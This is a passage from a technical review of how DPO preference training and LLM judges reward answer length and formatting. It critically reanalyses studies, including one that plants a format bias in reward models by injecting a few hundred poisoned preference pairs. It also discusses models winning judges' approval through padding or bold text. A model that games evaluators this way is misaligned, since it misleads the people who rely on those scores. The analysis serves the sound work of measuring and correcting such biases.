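If the length difference matters this much, training only on pairs where the difference is in the same direction should have a visible effect. Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each subset and on the full dataset, then tested the resulting models on five benchmarks with checkable answers.

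| Training pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 40.56 | 37.17 | 49.69 |
| Chosen answer longer | 41.24 | 37.89 | 50.99 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 34.50 | 6.00 | 40.59 |
| Full dataset | 42.61 | 43.76 | 51.97 |

IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". The model trained on shorter chosen answers nearly always failed them, although the SFT model it started from had scored 37.

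The sum over tokens may explain this. In the second subset, every pair pushes $c$ down, so the model can lower the loss on all 27,000 pairs by making long answers less probable, whatever they contain. A model that stops too early would fail many IFEval instructions but should still do well on multiple-choice questions. This matches the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where the score fell by less than one point.

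Lu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models purely to response length. The experiment cannot establish that, because they selected the subsets by length instead of assigning pairs to them at random. The subsets could therefore differ in other ways. When the shorter answer wins, the longer one may be repetitive or wrong, the prompt may have asked for something brief, or the quality gap between the two answers may be narrower.

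Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. They trained on the same subsets with SamPO, a modified DPO loss that draws an equal number of tokens from each answer before adding up the log-ratios. On the pairs with shorter chosen answers, the benchmark average rose to 49.73 and the IFEval score to 33.93. Both runs used the same pairs, so the selection of pairs cannot explain the recovery. The unequal number of tokens in DPO's two sums must have contributed to the collapse.

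But unequal token counts may not be the main reason DPO models write long answers. If they were, SamPO should reliably shorten the answers, and its results are mixed. In Lu and colleagues' runs, it reduced the average from 372 to 339 tokens for Tulu2-13B-SFT but increased it from 54 to 70 on TL;DR. *BA-DPO* tested it on MultiPref with three seeds per model. With the 0.5B model, SamPO answers averaged 421 tokens, compared with 385 for ordinary DPO. With the 8B model, SamPO averaged 383 and DPO 378, a difference within the variation between seeds.

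A likely explanation is that the labels favour longer answers even when the loss counts the same number of tokens from each. Long answers contain recognisable content, such as phrases that introduce another point or paragraph. If these phrases are more common in chosen answers, the model can learn to produce them and so write longer answers.

### Which pairs affect the model most

Lu and colleagues also claim that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, so that DPO learns from long chosen answers and neglects short ones. One can check this against the gradient for a single pair:

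$$-\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) \right].$$

The size of this gradient depends on the weight $\sigma(-m)$ and on the number of token terms in the brackets. A larger margin *lowers* the weight. In the example with $c = 0.05$, the weight is 0.38 when the chosen answer is longer and 0.62 when it is shorter. Both pairs have 500 token terms, so the pair with the "overestimated" reward has less influence, which is the opposite of the claim. As $c$ grows, the pairs with shorter chosen answers gain weight and pull $c$ down more strongly, which is why it settles at 0.02 in the 55% dataset.

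The claim is more plausible for pairs in which *both* answers are long. With answers of 30 and 20 tokens and the same $c$, the margin is 0.05 and the weight is 0.49, but there are only 50 token terms. The weight times the number of terms is 24 for the short pair and 189 for the long one, nearly eight times as much. The true ratio is probably lower, because gradients from different tokens partly cancel. Long pairs can still dominate training in this sense, but they push the model towards whichever answer the labeller chose, even if it is the shorter one.

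Liu and colleagues offer a different derivation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that the derivatives have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}.$$

A longer answer usually has a much smaller probability, because each token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If the chosen answer is longer, the derivative for that answer is therefore much larger, and Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO favours it.

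The algebra is correct, but training changes the probabilities only through the model's parameters. When an answer is very improbable, a change in the parameters also moves its probability very little, since $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi$. The factor of $\pi$ on the right cancels the $\pi$ in the denominator, leaving the gradient above, in which both answers have the same weight. The derivation therefore does not explain why DPO would favour long answers.

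*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, makes the safer claim that the gradient encourages verbosity if chosen answers are *systematically* longer. This holds for $c$ in the simplified model. At the first step, every pair has a weight of one half, so the gradient on $c$ is proportional to the average length difference.

### Length on the model's own answers

Park and colleagues propose a second explanation, that DPO learns an implicit reward that works reasonably well on the answer pairs in the dataset but overvalues length on other text. They plotted implicit reward against length for several models trained with $\beta = 0.1$. The two were almost unrelated on the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset, but on answers the models had written themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward.

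Some of this difference would appear in any trained model. When a model samples a token from its own probabilities, the expected log-ratio of that token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Each additional token therefore tends to add to the implicit reward. If training had only taught a model to use British spellings instead of American ones, its longer answers would contain more British spellings and so have higher implicit rewards, even without any preference for length.

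Park and colleagues' own results give some support to this reading. The correlation also appeared in models they trained with a length penalty, whose answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's. The 30% to 46% figure is therefore weak evidence that a preference for length drives the growth.

The near-zero correlation on the stored answers may not hold generally either. *BA-DPO* measured how often the implicit reward agreed with annotators on held-out MultiPref pairs. For DPO, agreement was higher when one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, by 13 percentage points with the 0.5B model and 9 points with the 8B model. The ordinary DPO models had probably been using length, rather than just finding such pairs easier to judge, because the gap shrank to five points or less when the researchers added a term to the loss for each annotator's length bias.

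Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended the analysis to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models, especially the smallest, and in models that had stayed closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies on simple features such as length. However, models that stay close to the reference also tend to write shorter answers, so the share of the implicit reward explained by length is a poor guide to how long the answers will be.

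They also show why DPO can favour answers that nobody has labelled. The loss depends only on the stored answers, and many different models can minimise it. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains two labels comparing the first and second, with a different one preferred each time. The loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally probable, whether each has a probability of 50% or each has zero and the unlabelled third answer has 100%. Similarly, labels on answers of around 80 tokens do little to determine how the model should treat answers of 300.

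A decoding experiment by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggests that DPO makes some very long answers probable. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable answer by keeping several partial answers in parallel. Since every extra token lowers an answer's probability, the search should favour short answers. With Pythia 2.8B trained on TL;DR, five beams raised the win rate by 10% to 15%. With more than five, the average length rose sharply and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4, the judge, is known to favour long answers.

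### Win rate peaks early while length keeps growing

Length also responds quickly to training. Park and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF for two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$ and at intervals had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to the chosen ones in the dataset. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate had peaked. After that, the answers kept getting longer and the model kept moving away from the reference, but the win rate did not improve.

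They suspect that the model first learned to write longer answers, which the judge rewarded, and then failed to learn subtler aspects of quality. A second run, with the length penalty, fits this account. Its answers hardly grew at first, its win rate rose throughout, and it finished ahead of the ordinary run even though its answers were about half as long. If the early gain had come entirely from better content, the penalty should not have delayed it so much.

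Length is unlikely to be the whole reason for the early peak, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern on TL;DR with a 6.9B model. When $\beta$ was low, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of an epoch and then declined. The same happened with two other losses, IPO and SLiC. They also trained a 2.8B model with the length penalty, and its win rate still fell once the model had moved far enough from the reference. Other learned habits must also have made the answers worse, or at least lowered the judge's opinion of them.

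The early peak does not occur in every setting. In Lu and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, answers kept getting longer over three epochs of DPO, and test performance improved too. Where the peak does occur, as on HH-RLHF, a rerun that stops after a tenth of an epoch could match the win rate of one that continues for two epochs, and its answers would be considerably shorter.

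## How formatting habits pass from preference data to a trained model

Formatting is harder to trace through training than length. Every answer has a length, but only about 3% of answers in binarised UltraFeedback contain bold text, so most pairs carry no information about bolding. In an experiment first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a format bias of known size into a reward model, then used that model to label data for DPO.

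### Planting a format bias

Zhang and colleagues first deleted the UltraFeedback pairs in which either answer used the formatting under study, leaving 71,600. They then added a small number of matched pairs. To make these, they collected answers from seven open chat models, kept the ones that contained a list (or bold text), and removed the formatting to make a second version with the same words. They always labelled the formatted version as the chosen answer.

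They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct as a reward model on each mixture for one epoch and tested it on 200 matched pairs per feature. A reward model without a formatting bias should score the formatted version higher about half the time. In each run below, the injected pairs involved only one feature, either bold text or lists.

| Injected pairs | Approximate number | Bold version preferred (%) | List version preferred (%) |
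|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5 |

About 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and using ten times as many raised it by only eight points. The preference for bold text grew slowly at first, then jumped between 250 and 500 pairs. When the researchers injected 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs together, the preferences were 83% for bold text and 80% for lists. They used more list pairs because bold text tended to dominate when the shares were equal.

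If 0.7% of the pairs are injected, a training batch of 128 contains about one. This can be enough to teach a preference for lists, because the answer with the list is preferred in every injected pair and the remaining pairs have no lists in either answer. The model probably doesn't have to learn to recognise formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one that consistently responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Such features appear in early layers and transfer well between models, so a reward model may only need to learn to attach a score to a feature it already has.

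An audit could easily miss a bias this small. When 0.7% of the pairs are injected, a rule that chooses the answer with a list picks the preferred answer in only 50.35% of all pairs.

Real preference data is less consistent because the formatted answer sometimes loses, so a more realistic test would keep the original formatted pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this in a later run, and the reward model preferred bold text in 89% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. Their description doesn't make clear whether this run also included injected pairs, but it probably did, because *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the same two percentages for data with injected pairs. The identical figures also suggest that the later paper reused the earlier scores, so it should not count as a replication.

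### What filtering leaves behind

The reward model trained without any formatted pairs still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples does not fully remove the bias. The remaining preference may come from the starting model, since Llama 3 8B Instruct uses bold text in about half of its own answers. It may also come from a preference for length, because bold markers make an answer slightly longer and the filtered pairs may still favour longer answers.

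But the evidence for any leftover bias is weak. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so 57.5% is only about two standard errors above 50%. A second reward model in the same paper, also trained after deleting formatted pairs, preferred bold text 49% of the time and lists 52.5%. Both candidate explanations also predict a leftover preference for lists, which the starting model uses even more often than bold text, but the first reward model preferred lists only 51% of the time.

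### From the reward model to the trained model

For the DPO experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the five, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. They then ran DPO for two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$ and counted formatting in the trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval questions. They did this with four reward models: the filtered one, one with injected bold pairs, one with injected list pairs and one with both.

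All four DPO models used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. The reward model with injected bold pairs led to more bold text than the filtered one. But the starting model already used bold text in 43% to 54% of its answers and lists in 57% to 68%, depending on the prompts and sampling settings.

Lists increased even with the *filtered* reward model, which had shown almost no preference for lists in the matched pairs. This is probably because sampled answers differ in more than their formatting. If the answers with lists also tend to be longer or more thorough, a reward model that rewards length or thoroughness will still favour them. Removing a direct preference for lists from the labeller may therefore not stop lists from becoming more common.

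A simpler experiment supports this. The same starting model wrote up to 256 answers per prompt, and only the answer with the highest reward was kept. Formatting increased with all four reward models, including the filtered one. With the reward model that had both kinds of injected pairs, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Because the starting model was not trained further, these increases come entirely from which answers the reward model selected.

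The starting model also limits how much of a formatting habit the trained model can pick up. In another run, Zhang and colleagues started with a Llama 3 8B SFT model that used much less formatting, and labelled its answers with the reward model trained on both kinds of injected pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold text (%) | Answers with lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.37 | 26.96 |
| After offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 |

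The reward model rewarded both features about equally, yet lists gained 18 points and bold text only 4. The SFT model rarely wrote bold text, so DPO had few examples to learn from. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text, then at most 1.9% of prompts (about 1,100 of 60,000) have one with bold text among their five samples. When the researchers instead sampled new answers in three rounds, bold text reached 26.9%, probably because each round started from a model that used it more.

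Habits learned in supervised fine-tuning can also remain after DPO. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared the released Tülu 3 models before and after DPO and found that unintended behaviours from the fine-tuning data generally persisted. Some became stronger and others weaker, and the researchers could not predict which. A DPO model's frequent use of lists may therefore come from the fine-tuning data rather than the preference pairs.

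*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives some further evidence of the reward model's role. In its example answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3, DPO with ordinary reward-model labels added length, bold markers and paragraph breaks. Most of the increase disappeared when the researchers corrected the reward model for these features. These few examples illustrate the effect but don't measure its size.

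### Zephyr's implicit reward

Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on fresh answers labelled by a reward model, so their runs are only indirect evidence about a plain rerun, which uses stored answers and labels. Zephyr is a closer case because its developers ran DPO directly on binarised UltraFeedback.

Zhang and colleagues computed Zephyr's implicit reward for both answers in each matched pair and counted how often the formatted one scored higher. Their caption lists Zephyr as its own reference model, which would make every implicit reward zero, but they link to mistral-7b-sft-beta, which *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists as Zephyr's SFT model. They ran the same test on FsfairX, a separate reward model trained on the RLHFlow-Preference mixture. In the table, a gap is the percentage of chosen answers with the feature minus the percentage of rejected answers with it.

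| Feature | Gap in RLHFlow data (points) | FsfairX prefers feature (%) | Gap in UltraFeedback (points) | Zephyr prefers feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.7 | 95.5 | +0.5 | 37.5 |
| List | +4.2 | 68.5 | +6.6 | 50 or 82 |
| Emoji | −0.1 | 15 | +0.1 | 26.5 |
| Exclamation mark | −0.5 | 28.5 | −1.5 | 72 |
| Link | +0.3 | 64.5 | +0.9 | 58 |
| Affirmative phrase | +0.4 | 59.5 | −0.8 | 21 |

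For FsfairX, the direction of the gap matches the direction of the preference for all six features. The size of the gap is a poor guide to the strength of the preference, since the gap for bold text is less than a point but the preference for it is 95.5%.

Zephyr's formatting preferences match its training data much less closely. Zhang and colleagues report that it favours only exclamation marks and links, and describe this as consistent with the data. That is true of links, but exclamation marks are slightly rarer in UltraFeedback's chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Zephyr also disfavours bold text, which is slightly more common in the chosen answers.

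The result for lists is uncertain. The paper's main table gives the list version a 50% win rate, but its detailed counts show 82% wins and 18% losses. If the detailed counts are right, lists have the highest win rate of any feature with Zephyr. Lists also have the largest gap in UltraFeedback, so Zephyr would then be reasonable evidence that a format bias can pass from fixed pairs into the implicit reward. If the 50% figure is right, there is little sign of such a transfer.

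The test may also be biased against some features. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and bold markers, emojis and phrases such as "Sure" all add tokens. If Zephyr's log-ratios are mostly negative, as they were in the TL;DR runs by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, adding almost any token would tend to lower an answer's score. Zephyr scored well below 50% on all three features, which is consistent with this explanation. FsfairX gives each answer a single score, so it does not have this problem.

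### Formatting before and after DPO on fixed pairs

A more direct approach is to run DPO on an unchanged public dataset and measure how much formatting the model's answers contain before and after. Such measurements are scarce. *BA-DPO* reports the clearest one, using MultiPref and three seeds for each of two models.

The labels in MultiPref favour formatting. When only one of the two answers contained Markdown, the markup used for bold text, lists and headings, the formatted answer won by about 2.7 to 1. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits preference labels encourage, also found a preference for structured formatting in MultiPref. This trait scored 0.23 in MultiPref and 0.17 in chatbot-arena data, on a scale where positive values mean that the labels favour the trait.

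Even so, DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown.

| Model | Answers with Markdown before DPO (%) | After DPO (%, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 58.3 | 61.8 ± 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56.0 | 56.7 ± 3.4 |

Both changes are within the variation between seeds. In the same runs, answers grew by 96 and 68 tokens, although the labels favoured longer answers and formatted answers about equally. The formula for the end point of DPO training predicts a huge increase in formatting. At $\beta = 0.1$, it raises the 2.7-to-1 odds to the tenth power, which gives a factor of about 20,000. Part of the 2.7 probably reflects length and content instead of formatting, but training evidently stopped far short of this end point.

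Formatting may have changed so little for several reasons. Only 26% of the judgments compared a formatted answer with an unformatted one, whereas 59% compared answers of clearly different lengths. The researchers also adjusted the Markdown rate for length, so the rate excludes any extra formatting that came with longer answers. Finally, they had fine-tuned both models on the answers that most annotators chose, so the models may have picked up some of the formatting habit before DPO began.

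The implicit reward did pick up the preference. On held-out pairs, both DPO models agreed with annotators about 7 percentage points more often when only one answer had Markdown. Adding a term to the loss for annotators' format bias almost eliminated this difference in the smaller model and halved it in the larger one. A format preference in the implicit reward, as in the Zephyr test, therefore does not prove that the model writes more formatted answers.

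Formatting habits can still surface when training penalises length. In a control run with the smaller model, *BA-DPO* used a strong length penalty that cut answers to an average of 138 tokens. The Markdown rate rose to 70%, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO from the same starting model. The researchers think the training pressure moved from length to formatting.

MultiPref is only one dataset, but researchers could measure more models without training any. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists public SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 3 and of several Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models. Researchers could count lists and bold text in answers from each pair, although a single released DPO model would not show how much the result varies between seeds.

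## How an LLM judge rewards length and formatting

Longer and more heavily formatted answers raise a model's win rate only if the judge prefers them, so the size of a win-rate gain depends on the judge as well as the training data.

A simple model of the judge's verdict, similar to Bradley-Terry, shows how the two interact. Let $q$ be the difference in quality between the tested answer and the baseline answer. Let $d$ be the difference in some surface feature, for example 1 if only the tested answer has bold text. The judge prefers the tested answer with probability

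$$\sigma(q + b\,d),$$

where $b$ is the weight the judge gives to the feature. Training can raise the win rate by increasing $q$, or by increasing $d$ if $b$ is positive. The two look the same in the final score.

The training labels also put some weight $a$ on the feature. Training pushes $d$ up if $a$ is positive and down if it is negative, so the artifact in the win rate is roughly proportional to the product $ab$. If the same language model labels the data and judges the result in the same way, then $a = b$ and the product is $a^2$, which is never negative. An unrelated judge could produce an artifact in either direction, but switching to one with similar biases changes little.

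GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers in AlpacaEval 2, so $a$ and $b$ probably have the same sign for many features. Their values may differ because the models are different versions and were given different tasks.

### Formatting in matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same kind of matched pairs they used for reward models, with 200 pairs per feature and ties counted as half a win. It preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases and the version with a list in about 76%. The rates for emojis, links, exclamation marks and phrases such as "Sure" were all between 80% and 89%. The standard errors were two or three percentage points, so chance can't explain any of these preferences.

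A rate of 89.5% means odds of about 8.5 to 1. If bold text multiplied the odds by 8.5 in ordinary comparisons too, adding it to an answer with a 20% chance of winning would raise that chance to 68%.

Bold text probably affects real comparisons less than this test suggests. The two answers in a matched pair have the same content, so the judge can only choose between them by formatting. A judge that used bold text only to break ties could also score 90% on this test, and its bias would hardly affect a real win rate. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which GPT-4 preferred an answer with bold text and worse content, so the bias can outweigh content, but they don't say how often this happens.

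The labels in binarised UltraFeedback barely favour bold text, so $a$ is close to zero and the product $ab$ is small. A plain rerun on this dataset should therefore gain little from bold text, even with a judge that strongly favours it. Lists and length are more likely to cause an artifact, because both the labels and the judge favour them.

### When the labeller is also the judge

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own output. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and each set of answers was used to fine-tune a separate copy of Mistral 7B, called a student. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged both students. For each student, the researchers calculated the percentage by which the win rate from the judge that trained it exceeded the average win rate from the two judges. The preference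 leakage score is the average of these two percentages.

Fine-tuning on written answers gave a score of 23.6%, averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The DPO runs started from a model fine-tuned on human-written data and used the two language models only to label pairs of answers. Their score was lower, at 5.2% on average and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. If a student averaged 50% across the two judges, a score of 2.7% would mean 51.4% from the related judge and 48.6% from the other.

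Li and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models memorise less of their data in pairwise training. A simpler explanation is that a label passes on much less of the labeller's style than a full written answer does.

The leakage was also weaker when the data generator and the judge were related but not identical. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generated the fine-tuning data and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges. Li and colleagues did not repeat this test with DPO, but for UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval, the part of the artifact specific to the GPT-4 family is probably just a few points.

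However, the score only measures differences between judges. If GPT-4o and Gemini both prefer long answers, both will favour whichever student writes more, and the score will be zero. This may be why GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had almost no leakage as a pair (−0.1% with Mistral 7B). A low score does not rule out a large artifact from biases that most judges share.

To find out what the judges were responding to, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning.

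| Judges | No rewriting | Style removed | Format removed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Style and format appear to account for much of the leakage in the first two pairs. But changing only the wording removed over a third of the leakage for GPT and Gemini, so some of the drop may come from passing every answer through the same rewriting model.

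### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the information that a longer answer may contain from the other things a judge values. They assume that the quality judge $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x).$$

$D$ is *desirability*, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, not on length. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the tested answer has the higher $Q$.

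The test used AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the tested model, the baseline and the judge, so an unmodified answer wins 50% of the time. The first experiment changed the answers' desirability and kept their information mass about the same. Biased, contradictory, illogical and toxic answers all won well under 50% of the time, and answers written to be logical won more than 50% of the time.

GPT-4 Turbo's judgments evidently depend on more than length. In one condition, the researchers pasted the same answer three times, which tripled its length but added no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. In another, they asked for long answers full of broad, unrelated detail, and these also lost heavily.

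The second experiment varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, preferred the detailed answers to the baseline 66% of the time and the concise ones 16% of the time. Human raters largely agreed, at 62% and 11%. Much of the judge's reward for length therefore reflects a preference for detail that people share.

These experiments show that desirability and information mass both matter, but they don't show that the two add together as they do in the formula. Desirability is a probability and information mass is an entropy, so it isn't clear what their sum would mean. Information mass also doesn't distinguish useful detail from detail nobody asked for.

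Hu and colleagues then compared the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. This directly tests the concern about a shared labeller and judge, since Tülu 2's preference data was UltraFeedback and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. They scored each model against the standard AlpacaEval baseline and, in a method they call AdapAlpaca, against baseline answers of similar length.

| Tülu 2 size | Mean length before and after DPO | Standard win rate (%) | Length-matched win rate (%) |
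|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6 → 8.3 | 5.8 → 9.0 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4 → 10.8 | 8.1 → 13.2 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3 → 15.7 | 10.9 → 17.9 |

DPO raised all three models' win rates on both the standard and length-matched tests, so length doesn't explain the whole gain. In percentage points, 68% to 84% of the gain remained after matching. But the length-matched win rates started higher, where one point is a smaller relative improvement. DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.3 to 2.7 on the standard test and by 1.6 to 1.8 on the matched one. Length therefore contributed a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5, or between a third and a half of the improvement in log-odds.

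When DPO made an answer longer, the matched test often compared it with a longer, more informative baseline answer. The test therefore removed credit for useful extra information as well as for padding, so the credit it removed wasn't purely an artifact.

### Padding and completeness

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two sets of answer pairs to test whether LLM judges reward padding or completeness. In 50 *expansion* pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborated on short answers without adding facts, lengthening them from an average of 64 words to 178. In 25 *truncation* pairs, Soumik cut thorough answers of about 485 words to about 40% of their length. A judge that responds only to length should prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds to content should prefer it only in the truncation pairs.

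The study also included 50 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and two people rated 30 of the pairs. The table converts Soumik's bias scores into win rates, counting a tie as half a win. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Longer answer wins, expansion pairs (%) | Complete answer wins, truncation pairs (%) | Markdown wins (%) | Markdown chosen on the 30 human-rated pairs (%) |
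|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 88 | 70 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 100 | 88 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 96 | 55 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 100 | 84 | 83 |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57 |

Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer answer in the expansion pairs, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured it. All five chose the complete answer in most truncation pairs. With only 50 expansion pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, so Claude's 44% rate of choosing the longer answer is within one standard error of neutral. The rates for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high to be due to chance. The expansion pairs are also flawed. In 16 of them, the "expansion" was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not the padded one.

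These results don't contradict those of Hu and colleagues, whose padded answers lost. Their padding was off-topic, while Soumik's elaborated on the original answer and seemed thorough.

The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, the win rate for the longer answer rose from 48% to 63% with GPT-4o and from 44% to 53% with Claude. A finding that Claude favours shorter answers therefore applies only to a particular prompt.

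Format bias was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama, and Claude had format bias but no length bias. Format bias also varied with the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always preferred Markdown for maths questions, but for creative writing Claude had no preference and Gemini only a weak one. Headings and lists may improve a technical answer, so part of the preference for Markdown could be good judgment. The human ratings suggest that most of it isn't, but two raters, one of them Soumik, are too few to settle this.

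*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used more human raters, collecting three judgments for each of 100 pairs per feature. It compared their majority votes with the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges deviated most from people on length and vagueness. Four reward models in the same study disagreed with people about lists only about 15% of the time, their lowest rate for any feature. The raters evidently liked lists too, so a judge's preference for lists is weaker evidence of bias than a preference for padding.

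### Judges from late 2025 and 2026

Two larger studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether length bias persists. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Most of their English prompts come from AlpacaEval. They tested twelve judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and ten chose the longer answer more often than the human annotators did. This comparison is useful because the answers are ordinary model outputs and the human votes account for cases where the longer answer is better.

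By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They suggest that length bias has become a much smaller practical problem over two generations of models, but warn against generalising because they used a single set of instructions and switched off the newer models' reasoning.

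These correlations are suspiciously small. On this many pairs, a judge that chose at random would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, and a good judge should show a clearly positive one wherever longer answers tend to be better. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the calculation may not have swapped the lengths along with the answers, which would cancel out any length preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B both had correlations near zero here, although both clearly preferred longer answers in Soumik's expansion pairs. The PRIMEAPE result is therefore the more convincing of the two, and length bias probably remains common among recent judges.

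Giving the judge a rubric may not reduce length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case in which criteria met by including something made up 90.2% of a rubric's weight. Longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria, so the rubric itself rewarded length.

### Reward models that penalise long answers

Reward models often label the data for newer preference datasets. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found that all ten reward models they tested scored detailed answers above ordinary ones, and ordinary ones above concise ones. Some reward models now have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* reports results for five reward models on the maths test described earlier, where the wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. The table gives the share of questions on which each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

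| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Verbose correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than guessing when the answers were about equally long, so its 83.7% comes almost entirely from length. The four newer models were 8 to 25 points less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, and the researchers think the curation overcorrected.

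Some of the drop could come from mistakes that Llama 3.1 8B may have introduced when it wrote the verbose versions. But when the researchers removed the direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to length, accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork's Qwen3 8B. So length must explain much of the drop in these two models.

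The penalty may not extend to other kinds of question. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, Skywork's Llama model gave somewhat higher rewards to longer answers. The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. This is not necessarily a bias, since longer answers may be better on that benchmark.

If a reward model with a length penalty labels the pairs, $a$ is negative. A judge that favours longer responses would then understate the improvement from training, and one that favours shorter responses would overstate it.

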